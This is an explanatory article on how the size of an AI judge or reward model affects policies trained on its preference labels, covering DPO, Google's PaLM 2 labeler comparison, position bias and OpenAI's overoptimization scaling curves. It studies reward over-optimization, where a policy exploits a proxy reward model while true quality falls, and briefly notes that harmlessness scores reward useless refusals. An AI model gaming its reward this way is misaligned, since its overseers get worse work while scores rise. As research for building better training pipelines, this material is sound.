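# How the size of an AI judge affects models trained on its preference labels

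## How an AI judge's preferences train another model

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Developers then adjust its behaviour with smaller, more selective data, much of it preference labels, which record which of two answers to the same prompt is better. People supplied the labels in early work, so the method was called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paying people to compare answers is slow and expensive, so many developers now use another language model instead, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The model that compares or scores answers is the judge, though researchers also call it a labeler, annotator, grader, critic or supervisor. The model being trained is the policy.

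Researchers measure a judge's size in parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. Experiments have used judges ranging from 125 million parameters to GPT-4-class systems. A larger judge costs more to run on every pair of answers, and it is unclear how much the extra expense improves the model trained on its labels.

### One prompt, from two answers to a trained policy

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), a study from OpenAI, includes a Reddit post by a twenty-year-old man who is about to go on his first real date. He and the girl will cycle to the beach, and he wants to know what to bring. The policy, the model being trained, has to summarize the post in fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). By this point the policy has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or training on example answers, in this case summaries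 that Reddit users wrote of their own posts.

Developers draw two summaries of a post from the policy. One might mention the poster's date with a girl he met a few days ago, and the other his first ever date, the cycling and his nerves. If the judge picks the second, it becomes the winning answer $y_w$ and the first becomes the losing answer $y_l$. Together with the prompt $x$, here the post, they form one preference label, written $(x, y_w, y_l)$.

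The older way to use such labels goes through a reward model, a model that gives any single answer a numerical score. Developers typically copy the SFT model and add an output layer that produces one number, $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula of 1952 for paired comparisons, connects scores to preferences:

$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma(d), \qquad d = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

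The left side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ as an answer to prompt $x$, $d$ is the lead of the first score over the second, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training then looks for the parameters that make the recorded labels most probable, by minimizing

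$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x_i,w_i) - r_\phi(x_i,l_i)\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of labels, and label number $i$ has the prompt $x_i$, the winner $w_i$ and the loser $l_i$. If the reward model puts the labelled winner one point ahead, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss; if it puts the labelled loser one point ahead, the pair adds 1.31. Only differences between scores matter, so the scale has no natural zero.

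Reinforcement learning comes next. The policy writes fresh summaries, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring text more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the objective as

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

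Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, produces answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the SFT model. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and the policy's answers to them. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from the frozen copy, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on text that resembles its training data. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with weaker and stronger penalties and had people compare the resulting summaries with the human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.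 Researchers call this over-optimization, and it is one reason why a good score from the reward model doesn't guarantee a good policy.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without a separate reward model. They start from the fact that the objective above has a known solution,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

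in which $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from that of another. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula leaves a loss in the policy's own probabilities:

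$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(g_\theta(x_i,w_i) - g_\theta(x_i,l_i)\big), \qquad g_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The quantity $g_\theta$ replaces the reward model's score and serves as an implicit reward. Training raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, giving the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward still ranks opposite to the label. A mistaken label therefore has the most influence when the implicit reward already ranked the pair correctly.

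### How a judge produces a label

Neither loss depends on whether a person or a model supplied the label. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), a Google study, describes how to get labels from a general language model. The prompt opens with instructions, which in the fuller version define a good summary by its coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The post and two numbered summaries follow, and the prompt ends with "Preferred Summary=". The researchers then take the model's probabilities that the next token is "1" or "2" and rescale them to add up to one. Because models, especially smaller ones, tend to favour an answer for its position, the researchers run each pair twice with the order swapped and average the results. If the judge gives the cycling summary 0.7 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, the label is 0.6.

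A label of 0.6 carries more information than a bare choice, and the reward-model loss can use it. With $p$ as the judge's probability for $y_1$, the loss for one pair becomes

$$-\,p \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big) - (1-p)\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1)\big)$$

so that the reward model learns a small difference in score from a doubtful pair and a large one from a clear pair. Lee and colleagues also tried having the judge write out its reasons before they read off the two probabilities, which raised its agreement with people on summaries.

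A simpler method is to have the judge write a verdict, such as "The first response is better," and have a program extract the choice. This works even when a provider does not expose token probabilities, but it does not record how confident the judge was.

Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, took their labels from a trained model's scores. They split a human-labelled dataset in two and trained a small model, with as few as 125 million parameters, on one part with SFT and then DPO. For each pair of answers in the other part, they hid the human label and computed the small model's implicit reward for both answers, $\beta \log(\pi_w(y\mid x)/\pi_w^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x))$, where $\pi_w$ is the small model after DPO and $\pi_w^{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the same model before it. They labelled the answer with the higher reward as the winner. An ordinary reward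 model's scores can be used to label pairs in the same way.

A result about "small judges" means little without knowing whether they were prompted or trained. Google's judge is prompted, so its standard of quality comes from its general training and the prompt. Tao and Li's is trained on human labels, from which it has learned what annotators tend to choose on this particular task. Such training can make up for a large difference in size. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly asks models to pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The best overall score, 84.1, went to a trained reward model with 8 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading general model of its time and presumably a far larger one, scored 79.5 as a prompted judge, and Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5. Gemini did beat the small model in mathematics, 89.8 to 77.6, which suggests that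 training on preferences is a poor substitute for being able to solve the problem. These models date from mid-2025, and newer prompted judges may well do better.

The judge usually labels a fixed set of response pairs before training, so even a very large judge runs only once or twice per pair. A reward model trained on those labels then replaces the judge during reinforcement learning, or DPO trains the policy directly on the labeled pairs. The judge, reward model and policy can all be different sizes. Lee and colleagues normally used the large version of Google's PaLM 2 as the judge and the extra-small version as both reward model and policy. Some experiments on "judge size" vary the labeler, as Google's comparison of three PaLM 2 sizes did, while others vary the reward model.

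In online judging, the judge labels or scores the policy's new answers during training. Lee and colleagues built a version in which the judge rates each answer from 1 to 10. They take the probability $P(i \mid y, x)$ of each rating $i$, compute the average $s(y\mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x)$, rescale it to lie between −1 and 1 and use it as the reward. This avoids a problem with reward models, which learn from the early policy's answers and become less reliable as the policy moves away from them. But the judge must run on every answer the policy writes, so a larger judge uses more compute throughout training.

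### The two datasets that recur

Many of the experiments use the same two collections of human labels. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes one of them, Anthropic's set of helpful and harmless dialogues, usually called HH-RLHF. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, and chose between two responses at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they chose the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the *more harmful* response, so training treats the response they rejected as the preferred one. The first batch held 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, and later batches added mostly helpfulness data.

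For the HH-RLHF labels, Anthropic largely let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and it did not screen the crowdworkers for agreement. When Anthropic's researchers labelled about 320 of the comparisons themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Bai and colleagues suspected that this sample was unusually poor. Even so, a judge that disagrees with an HH-RLHF label is not necessarily wrong.

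The other collection, Reddit TL;DR (for "too long; didn't read"), comes from Stiennon and colleagues. It has 123,169 posts with summaries written by the posters, and the researchers released 64,832 human comparisons between pairs of summaries. To limit the influence of length, they kept only posts whose original summary was 24 to 48 tokens long. They also trained their labelers closely, answered their questions in a shared chat room and checked their work throughout. Labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. These labels are much cleaner than those of HH-RLHF, though people still disagree about some of them.

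### Agreement, reward-model accuracy and policy quality

Researchers use these datasets to measure agreement, reward-model accuracy and policy quality. Agreement is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same answer as the human annotators. Reward-model accuracy is the share of held-out human comparisons in which the reward model gives the human choice the higher score. These two measures are the same when the judge is itself a trained reward model. Policy quality is how good the finished model's answers are. The most direct measure of it is the win rate, the share of prompts on which evaluators prefer one policy's answer to another's. The evaluators may be people or, more cheaply, a strong model such as GPT-4. Some studies instead report a gold reward, the average score from a separate and usually larger reward model that stands in for human judgment.

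These measure different things, as an experiment by Lee and colleagues shows. The researchers had the same judge label the summarization pairs under two prompts, a bare one and a detailed one that also asked for reasoning, and used each set of labels to train a policy.

| Prompt for the judge | Agreement with people | Reward-model accuracy | Policy's win rate over SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 76.1% | 77.9% | 63% |
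| Detailed, with reasoning | 78.0% | 74.2% | 67% |

The detailed prompt produced better labels and a better policy, even though the reward model trained on those labels was less accurate. In a direct comparison, human evaluators preferred its policy's summaries 59% of the time, or 55% after a correction for length. The researchers point out that one pair of policies is limited evidence. The agreement figures are also not strictly comparable with the accuracy figures, because they come from a filtered sample of pairs on which annotators had been confident. Still, the result shows that a study that measures reward-model accuracy but doesn't compare the resulting policies can rank two sets of labels in the wrong order.

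In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested more systematically how a reward model's accuracy affects the policy trained on it. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They then treated each reward model in turn as the true standard and the other nine as imperfect substitutes for it, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they optimized a policy against the substitute and measured how much of the possible improvement under the true standard it achieved. More accurate substitutes tended to give better policies, with a rank correlation of 0.75 when the policy drew several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, and 0.61 under PPO. The researchers call this relationship weak. The correlations look moderate, but reward models of similar accuracy did yield clearly different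 policies.

This is partly because accuracy measures only the order of two scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on the distance between them. A reward model could rank every pair of answers correctly and put a wide gap between sensible and nonsensical answers, but almost none between the sensible answers that the policy actually writes. Its accuracy would be perfect, but the policy would have almost nothing to learn from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time the policy needs for a given improvement is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the variance of the reward over the initial policy's answers, averaged over prompts. If $V$ falls by a factor of a thousand, this minimum time grows tenfold. The paper also proves that a policy can learn arbitrarily more slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model than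 from a very inaccurate one. This second proof assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, but experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters gave results consistent with it.

The variance depends on the policy as well as on the reward model, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor one for another. Malik and colleagues found a similar effect in practice, where reinforcement learning could go markedly worse when the reward model and the policy came from different model families. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that the best policies came from reward models of moderate accuracy. This result deserves less weight than the others because the reward models were built on Longformer, an older and much smaller kind of language model, and because other reward models, rather than people, graded the policies.

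Judge size affects the start of this chain. A smaller judge may agree less often with people, but the reward model may smooth out some of its errors, and the policy may respond more to the spread of the scores than to the last few points of accuracy. Small differences in agreement may also matter, as with Google's two prompts, where a two-point gain in agreement went with a visible gain in the policy. How much does a smaller judge worsen the labels, the reward model and the policy?

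## Google's comparison of three PaLM 2 sizes as labelers

Lee and colleagues measured all three effects within one family of models. They released a first version of their study in 2023 and a fuller one at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. Their judges were the Large (L), Small (S) and Extra-Small (XS) versions of PaLM 2, Google's 2023 general language model. The results can show whether a smaller judge does worse, but not how much quality falls each time the judge halves in size, because Google has not published the parameter counts.

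### The pipeline around the judge

The reward model and the policy both started as copies of one SFT model, made from PaLM 2 XS. The judge was a general PaLM 2 model without that fine-tuning. When only the judge's size changed, any difference between the finished policies should have come from the labels.

The researchers gave the judge the detailed prompt, whose instructions closely followed those Stiennon and colleagues wrote for their human labelers. The judge generated an explanation of its choice before the researchers recorded its probabilities. As in the method described earlier, they ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

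The researchers trained the reward model on these averaged probabilities, then trained the policy with a modified form of advantage actor-critic, a simpler relative of PPO. As the policy writes a summary, a second model, the value model, estimates at each token the score that the reward model will give the finished summary. The algorithm then makes each token more likely if the actual score is higher than the estimate at that token, and less likely if it is lower. The policy wrote about a million summaries during training.

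People then judged the policies. In the first version of the study, evaluators ranked four summaries of a post, without ties. The summaries came from the AI-labelled policy, the human-labelled policy, the SFT model and the original poster. The researchers collected 1,200 ratings. A 50% win rate over SFT would mean that preference training had not improved the summaries.

### Agreement and position bias by size

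| Judge | Agreement with people | Pairs where it chose the same position in both orders | Position it chose in those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 18% | First, 94% of the time |
| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | 21% | Second, 91% of the time |
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 56% | Second, 99% of the time |

Agreement fell by 4.2 points from L to S and by another 11.1 points from S to XS. Lee and colleagues measured it on 2,851 pairs of summaries, so the sampling error for the L judge is about 1.5 points either way, and the order of the three sizes is secure. Random guessing would score 50%, so XS's advantage over guessing was less than half of L's.

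The researchers measured agreement only on pairs where the human annotators had been confident. These pairs are presumably easier, so all three judges would probably agree with people less often on the full dataset. Lee and colleagues compare the 78.0% with the 73–77% agreement that Stiennon and colleagues measured among people, and conclude that the judge does rather well, but the filter probably makes this comparison too favorable to the model. The filter did not apply to the reward model's training data, where the judge labelled every pair, including the doubtful ones. Stiennon and colleagues had found that less confident human labels were less useful but still better to include than to leave out.

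Prompting and sampling also affected agreement. When the researchers put eight worked examples into the prompt, the L judge's agreement fell from 77.4% to 69.8%. When they had it write 16 randomly varied explanations for each order and averaged the verdicts, agreement fell from 78.0% to as low as 72.8%. Either change put the large judge's agreement below that of the small judge with a good prompt. An experiment comparing judges of different sizes could easily get the size of the gap wrong if its prompt happens to suit one of them.

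Position bias accounts for some of the decline. To measure it, the researchers showed the judge each pair of summaries in both orders and counted the pairs in which it preferred the same position both times, meaning its choice depended on the order. XS preferred the same position both times in more than half of all pairs.

Averaging over the two orders corrects much of the error from position bias, but it also moves the label closer to 50%, which the agreement figure does not measure. Let $q$ be the judge's preference for summary A on its content, and $b$ its bias towards whichever summary comes first, both on the scale that the logistic function $\sigma$ turns into a probability. The judge's probability for A is then $\sigma(q+b)$ when A comes first and $\sigma(q-b)$ when A comes second. A judge with $q = 0.5$ and $b = -2.5$ mildly prefers A but leans heavily towards the second position.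 It gives A a probability of 12% in the first order and 95% in the second. The average of 54% still favors A, but less than the 62% that a judge with the same $q$ and no position bias would give.

To measure agreement, the researchers round each label to a choice of one response before comparing it with the human's choice, so a label of 0.54 counts the same as one of 0.95. The reward model, however, learns from the unrounded number. Many of the XS judge's labels may have been close to 0.5, and such labels have little effect on the reward model, whether they are right or wrong.

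A rough calculation suggests that position bias could account for most of the gap between S and XS. If a judge's averaged label is a coin toss whenever it chose the same position twice, XS would have to agree with people on about 79% of the remaining pairs to reach its overall figure of 62.7%. The same calculation gives 80% for S and 84% for L. On this assumption, the two smaller models are almost equally good judges when they judge the content at all, but XS does so less often. The assumption is too harsh, since the averaged label keeps some information about content, and the pairs on which a judge picks the same response in both orders are probably easy ones. But the result fits the suggestion by Lee and colleagues that position bias contributes to the lower agreement of small judges.

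### Agreement and position bias in later judges

PaLM 2 is an old model, and three sizes of it are weak evidence for a general rule. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers and measured how far the first position's share of wins strayed from one half. Qwen 3 8B, the smallest open model in the group, strayed the most, by 0.192, with one position winning about 69% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 strayed by only 0.004. Among the other judges, size predicted this bias poorly. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro strayed less than Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.002 against 0.125), as one would expect, but GPT-5.4 strayed more than its cheaper version, GPT-5.4-mini (0.083 against 0.013).

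Comparing judges from the same model family gives a cleaner test of size, and the larger judges agree with humans clearly more often. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) had twelve judges compare 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages on five criteria, with ties allowed. Llama 3.1 matched the human verdict 27.8% of the time with 8 billion parameters and 55.5% with 70 billion. Qwen2.5 matched it 31.7% of the time with 7 billion and 46.2% with 72 billion.

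However, part of that gap comes from formatting failures rather than poorer judgment. The researchers asked for a written verdict in a fixed format and counted unreadable ones as errors. The small Llama gave a usable verdict only 74% of the time, against 98% for the large one. Google's method of reading the probabilities of "1" and "2" always yields a label, so small judges cannot fail in this way. Size predicted performance less well across model families. Averaged over criteria and languages, Qwen3-32B did about as well as GPT-5 and better than the Llama models with 70 billion parameters.

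The direction of position bias also varies. In PaLM 2 it reversed between L and S, and no one has established why. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested three newer judges on SummEval, a collection of rated news summaries. GPT-4o-mini's verdict depended on the order of the summaries for 329 pairs, and in 273 of these it chose whichever summary came second. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the same in 794 of its 908 order-dependent pairs. Both are the cheaper models in their families, and both leaned the same way as PaLM 2 S and XS. But Haiku 4.5 showed little position bias (0.041) when Norman and colleagues tested it on general conversations, so a judge that is nearly neutral on one task may be strongly biased on another.

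*The Format is the Filter* (2026) found that two of its three judges, DeepSeek and Qwen, leaned slightly towards the second position, while the third, Nemotron, leaned strongly towards the first. It concludes that these data do not support a steady relation between capability and position bias, and that three judges would be too few to establish one. The same caution applies to the three sizes of PaLM 2. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found no position bias in any of the 2026 language models it tested as judges, which conflicts with the figure for GPT-5.4 and may reflect a different test. It did find the bias in all the typed decision models it examined as cheaper replacements for such judges. For these models it recommends running each comparison in both orders, as Google did, which doubles the number of calls.

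### What the smaller judge did to the policy

Lee and colleagues trained one policy on labels from L and another on labels from XS, each through its own reward model. If agreement alone determined policy quality, a judge as weak as XS should have produced a visibly weaker policy.

| Measure | L as judge | XS as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | 78.0% | 62.7% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 74.2% | 66.4% |
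| Policy's win rate over SFT | 71% | 68% |
| The same, corrected for length | 59% | 59% |

The gap shrank at each stage, from 15.3 points in the labels to 7.8 in the reward models and 3 in the policies. The reward model trained on XS labels had a higher accuracy than the labels' own agreement rate. The two figures come from different samples of pairs, so the comparison is loose, but a reward model trained on tens of thousands of labels can average out some of their random errors.

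The last three-point gap, between 71% and 68%, may not be real. Its p-value is 0.07, so a gap at least this large would turn up about 7% of the time if the two policies were equally good. That is above the usual 5% threshold for significance, but the policies may still differ, because an experiment of this size could easily miss a true difference of a few points.

The correction for length removes the gap altogether. Preference training made the summaries longer, and evaluators tend to favour longer summaries because they cover more of the post. In the first version of the study, the AI-labelled policy's summaries averaged 164 characters and those of the SFT model 132. For each policy the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the evaluators' choices,

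$$\Pr(\text{policy beats SFT}) = \sigma\big(a + c\,\ell\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the length of the policy's summary divided by the length of the SFT summary, and $a$ and $c$ are the fitted numbers. They then set $\ell = 1$ and read off the win rate that the formula predicts for summaries of equal length. Both policies came out at 59%.

So for both judges, at least half of the improvement over SFT seems to be due to summary length, as does any lead the L judge's policy had. The researchers acknowledge that their method assumes a simple curve captures how length affects preference, and that it treats length as separate from quality, although a longer summary that covers more is often better. They suggest that training every policy to write summaries of the same length would be a sounder test.

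Two features of the XS experiment limit how far its result applies to other judges. First, the judge was the same size as the policy, which shows that a policy can learn from a judge no larger than itself, but the two were different models. The judge had gone through general instruction training, while the policy had learned to summarize Reddit posts. Second, XS judged summaries of varied quality from models built by Stiennon and colleagues. A small judge might find it harder to distinguish between two answers from a single good policy.

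### A small gap in agreement with a larger effect

The experiment with a bare and a detailed prompt, described earlier, suggests the opposite. The detailed prompt raised agreement by only 1.9 points, but the policy trained on its labels beat SFT four points more often than the bare prompt's policy did. The detailed prompt's policy also won 59% of direct comparisons between the two, and a binomial test confirmed that this differed from an even split. After correction for length, the win rates over SFT were 63% and 59%, still four points apart.

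As the judge's agreement increased, the win rate against SFT of the policy trained on its labels first fell and then rose. The XS judge had 62.7% agreement, and its policy beat SFT 68% of the time. The L judge with the bare prompt had 76.1% agreement, and its policy won 63% of the time. With the detailed prompt, the L judge had 78.0% agreement, and its policy won 71% of the time in one experiment and 67% in the other.

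The relationship between agreement and win rate was also inconsistent. Each point of agreement went with about two points of win rate between the two prompts, but only about a fifth of a point between XS and L. If the steeper slope had held down to XS's level of agreement, the XS judge's policy would have beaten SFT only about 35% of the time, meaning preference training would have made the model worse. Reward-model accuracy was no better as a predictor, since the policy trained with the most accurate of the three reward models (77.9%, from the bare prompt) had the lowest win rate.

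Some of the inconsistency in these results is measurement error. The detailed prompt's two win rates against SFT, 71% and 67%, came from the same judge. The human-labelled policy beat SFT in 73% of comparisons in the main experiment and 74% in a later one, but after the length correction the figures were 61% and 67%. Whether the researchers retrained these policies or only had people rate them again, repeating an experiment can move a result by four points or more, which is as much as the difference between judges or between prompts. Small differences between results from separate experiments therefore can't be compared on one chart.

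Comparing policies only through a common opponent can also miss part of the difference between them. If one policy beats SFT 67% of the time and another 63%, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that the first beats the second about 54% of the time. The observed figure was 59%, or 55% after the length correction, so the uncorrected gap was larger than the win rates over SFT implied. The policies trained with the L and XS judges were compared only through SFT, and the same calculation predicts that the L policy would beat the XS policy about 54% of the time. A direct comparison might have shown a larger or smaller gap.

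The two kinds of degradation may also produce different errors. Many of a smaller judge's mistakes may be random, so that they average out when the reward model is trained. With a bare prompt, the judge applies its own standard of "better", which may favor the same kind of summary in every pair, and the reward model would learn that bias. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would account for both results, and it would make the kind of error more important than the number of errors.

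In the same study, the researchers trained reward models on subsets of the L judge's labels. Accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. It was about 60% with 128 labelled pairs and already close to its final value with 5,000, about a twentieth of the dataset. They concluded that money might be better spent on a larger judge than on more labels. That follows if the goal is an accurate reward model, but their comparison of L with XS found no clear benefit to the finished policy from using the larger judge.

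### The same judge against human labels

The researchers mainly wanted to find out whether AI labels could replace human ones, and they used the L judge for all of those experiments. Besides summarization, they tested helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue, both with Anthropic's HH-RLHF data.

| Task and measure | SFT | Human labels (RLHF) | AI labels (RLAIF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, win rate over SFT | – | 73% | 71% |
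| Helpful dialogue, win rate over SFT | – | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue, share of harmless answers | 64% | 76% | 88% |

On the first two tasks, the differences were not significant. In direct comparisons, evaluators preferred the AI-labelled policy to the human-labelled one 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue. The human-labelled policy sometimes added plausible details that were not in the post it was summarizing, such as an age of 20 for a poster with anxiety, while the AI-labelled policy sometimes wrote less grammatically and ran sentences together.

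For harmless dialogue, the researchers replaced win rates with the share of answers that evaluators considered harmless, because two harmless answers are hard to rank. Training on AI labels produced a clearly higher share than training on human labels. The prompt gave the judge two worked examples and asked it to pick the *more harmful* answer, as in the human data.

It is unclear why a model did better than people here. The crowdworkers had followed their own ideas of harm, so a judge that applied one standard consistently may have given the policy a clearer signal. The harmless rate also favours caution, because it counts a refusal of a harmless request as harmless even though the answer is useless. The result does not directly show the effect of judge size, because no smaller judge labelled the dialogue data.

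Combining human and AI labels did not help either. A policy trained on both beat SFT 71% of the time, while one trained on human labels alone beat SFT 74% of the time in the same experiment. When evaluators compared the two policies directly, they preferred the one trained on both 48% of the time. The researchers think other combinations might work, such as training on AI labels first and then collecting human labels on the resulting policy's answers. They also estimate that AI labels cost far less than human ones.

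### The smallest judge as a direct scorer

Lee and colleagues then removed the reward model and rewarded the policy directly with PaLM 2 XS's ratings of the policy's new summaries, using the 1-to-10 method described earlier.

The policy that the XS judge scored directly beat SFT 74% of the time, compared with 68% for the policy that learned from XS labels through a reward model. In side-by-side comparisons, evaluators preferred the directly scored policy's summaries 60% of the time. The judge was the same size in both cases, so the six-point difference came from how the researchers used it. The 74% is also higher than the 71% achieved with the L judge's labels, although that comparison is across separate policies and the gap is within the range seen in repeated experiments.

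The researchers suspect that the reward model loses some of the judge's information in training, and that direct scoring avoids this loss. Another possible explanation is that the judge scores the policy's current summaries, whereas the reward model was trained on older summaries from other models. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations. It does show that an XS judge with 62.7% agreement in pairwise labelling can be used to train a policy as good as any in the study. If much of the judge's information is lost when training an XS reward model, the size of the reward model may matter as much as the size of the judge, but Google used the same size of reward model in every experiment.

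## OpenAI's scaling curves for reward-model size

Google's experiments varied the size of the labeler and kept the reward model's size fixed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used labels from a single source to train reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A reward model is also a judge, and the OpenAI study measures how its size affects the policy as optimization gets stronger.

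### A large reward model in place of people

Finding the point where over-optimization sets in requires measuring a policy's true quality many times during training. Human evaluators would make this very expensive, so Gao and colleagues instead used a gold reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, its 2022 instruction-following model. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as the winner. The researchers trained the smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing.

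The policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human-written answers. The researchers optimized it against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the researchers keep the one the proxy scores highest, while the policy stays the same. In reinforcement learning, PPO changes the policy's parameters. The researchers left the KL penalty out of the PPO runs, except in one experiment that tested it, because it widened the gap between the proxy's score and the gold score.

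The researchers then scored the resulting answers with the gold model, on a scale where the starting policy averages zero and one unit is one standard deviation of gold scores.

### Measuring the strength of optimization

The horizontal axis of every curve is the distance between the optimized policy and the starting policy,

$$d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$$

The KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so the researchers use its square root as the distance. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the divergence has an exact formula, $D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - (n-1)/n$. Choosing among 1,000 answers gives a divergence of 5.9 and a distance of 2.4. Choosing among 60,000 gives a divergence of 10.0 and a distance of 3.2, so the distance grows very slowly with the number of answers. Under PPO without a penalty, the distance grew roughly in proportion to the number of training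 steps.

Divergences are comparable only within one method. PPO needed far more divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling for the same improvement, because a policy can change its wording in many ways without making its answers better or worse.

### The two fitted formulas

In both methods the gold score first rose with distance and then fell, even as the proxy's own score kept rising. Gao and colleagues fitted these curves with

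$$R_{\mathrm{BoN}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma \log d)$$

where $R$ is the gold score and each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\gamma$. (The paper's letter for $\gamma$ is $\beta$, which also denotes the weight of the KL penalty.) The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast the policy improves at first, and $\gamma$ sets how fast the improvement wears off.

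The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then tested it with up to 60,000. It predicted the new scores well, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to the original data. The reinforcement-learning formula is less satisfactory because its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, so it must be wrong for very small changes. Alternatives with a finite slope either extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient.

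The coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. For both methods, $\gamma$ fell as the reward model grew. For reinforcement learning, one value of $\alpha$ fitted every size, so a larger reward model let the policy keep improving for longer but did not make it improve faster at the start.

Gao and colleagues link the two coefficients to different kinds of error. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, where $X$ and $Z$ are normally distributed. When the policy raises the proxy's score, the gold score rises on average by only the fraction $\mathrm{Var}(X)/(\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z))$ of that increase. Such noise makes $\alpha$ smaller, but it cannot make the gold score fall. The researchers think the fall happens mostly because the policy's answers move away from those on which the proxy was trained. For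 example, a proxy that has learned to prefer longer answers may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. On this reading, larger reward models have a lower $\gamma$ because they remain reliable on a wider range of answers.

One prompt in the study is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. When a proxy with 12 million parameters chose among 10 answers, it picked the correct one, a sponge, which had a gold score of 0.48. When it chose among 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which had a gold score of −0.34. Single prompts don't follow the average curve closely, but this one shows how a weak judge has more chances to make a mistake when it chooses among more answers.

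### Where the true score peaks for two sizes

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the slope $\alpha - 2\gamma d$ is zero at $d^* = \alpha/(2\gamma)$, where the gold score is $\alpha^2/(4\gamma)$. For reinforcement learning, the slope $\alpha - \gamma\log d - \gamma$ is zero at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\gamma - 1}$, where the gold score is $\gamma e^{\alpha/\gamma - 1}$.

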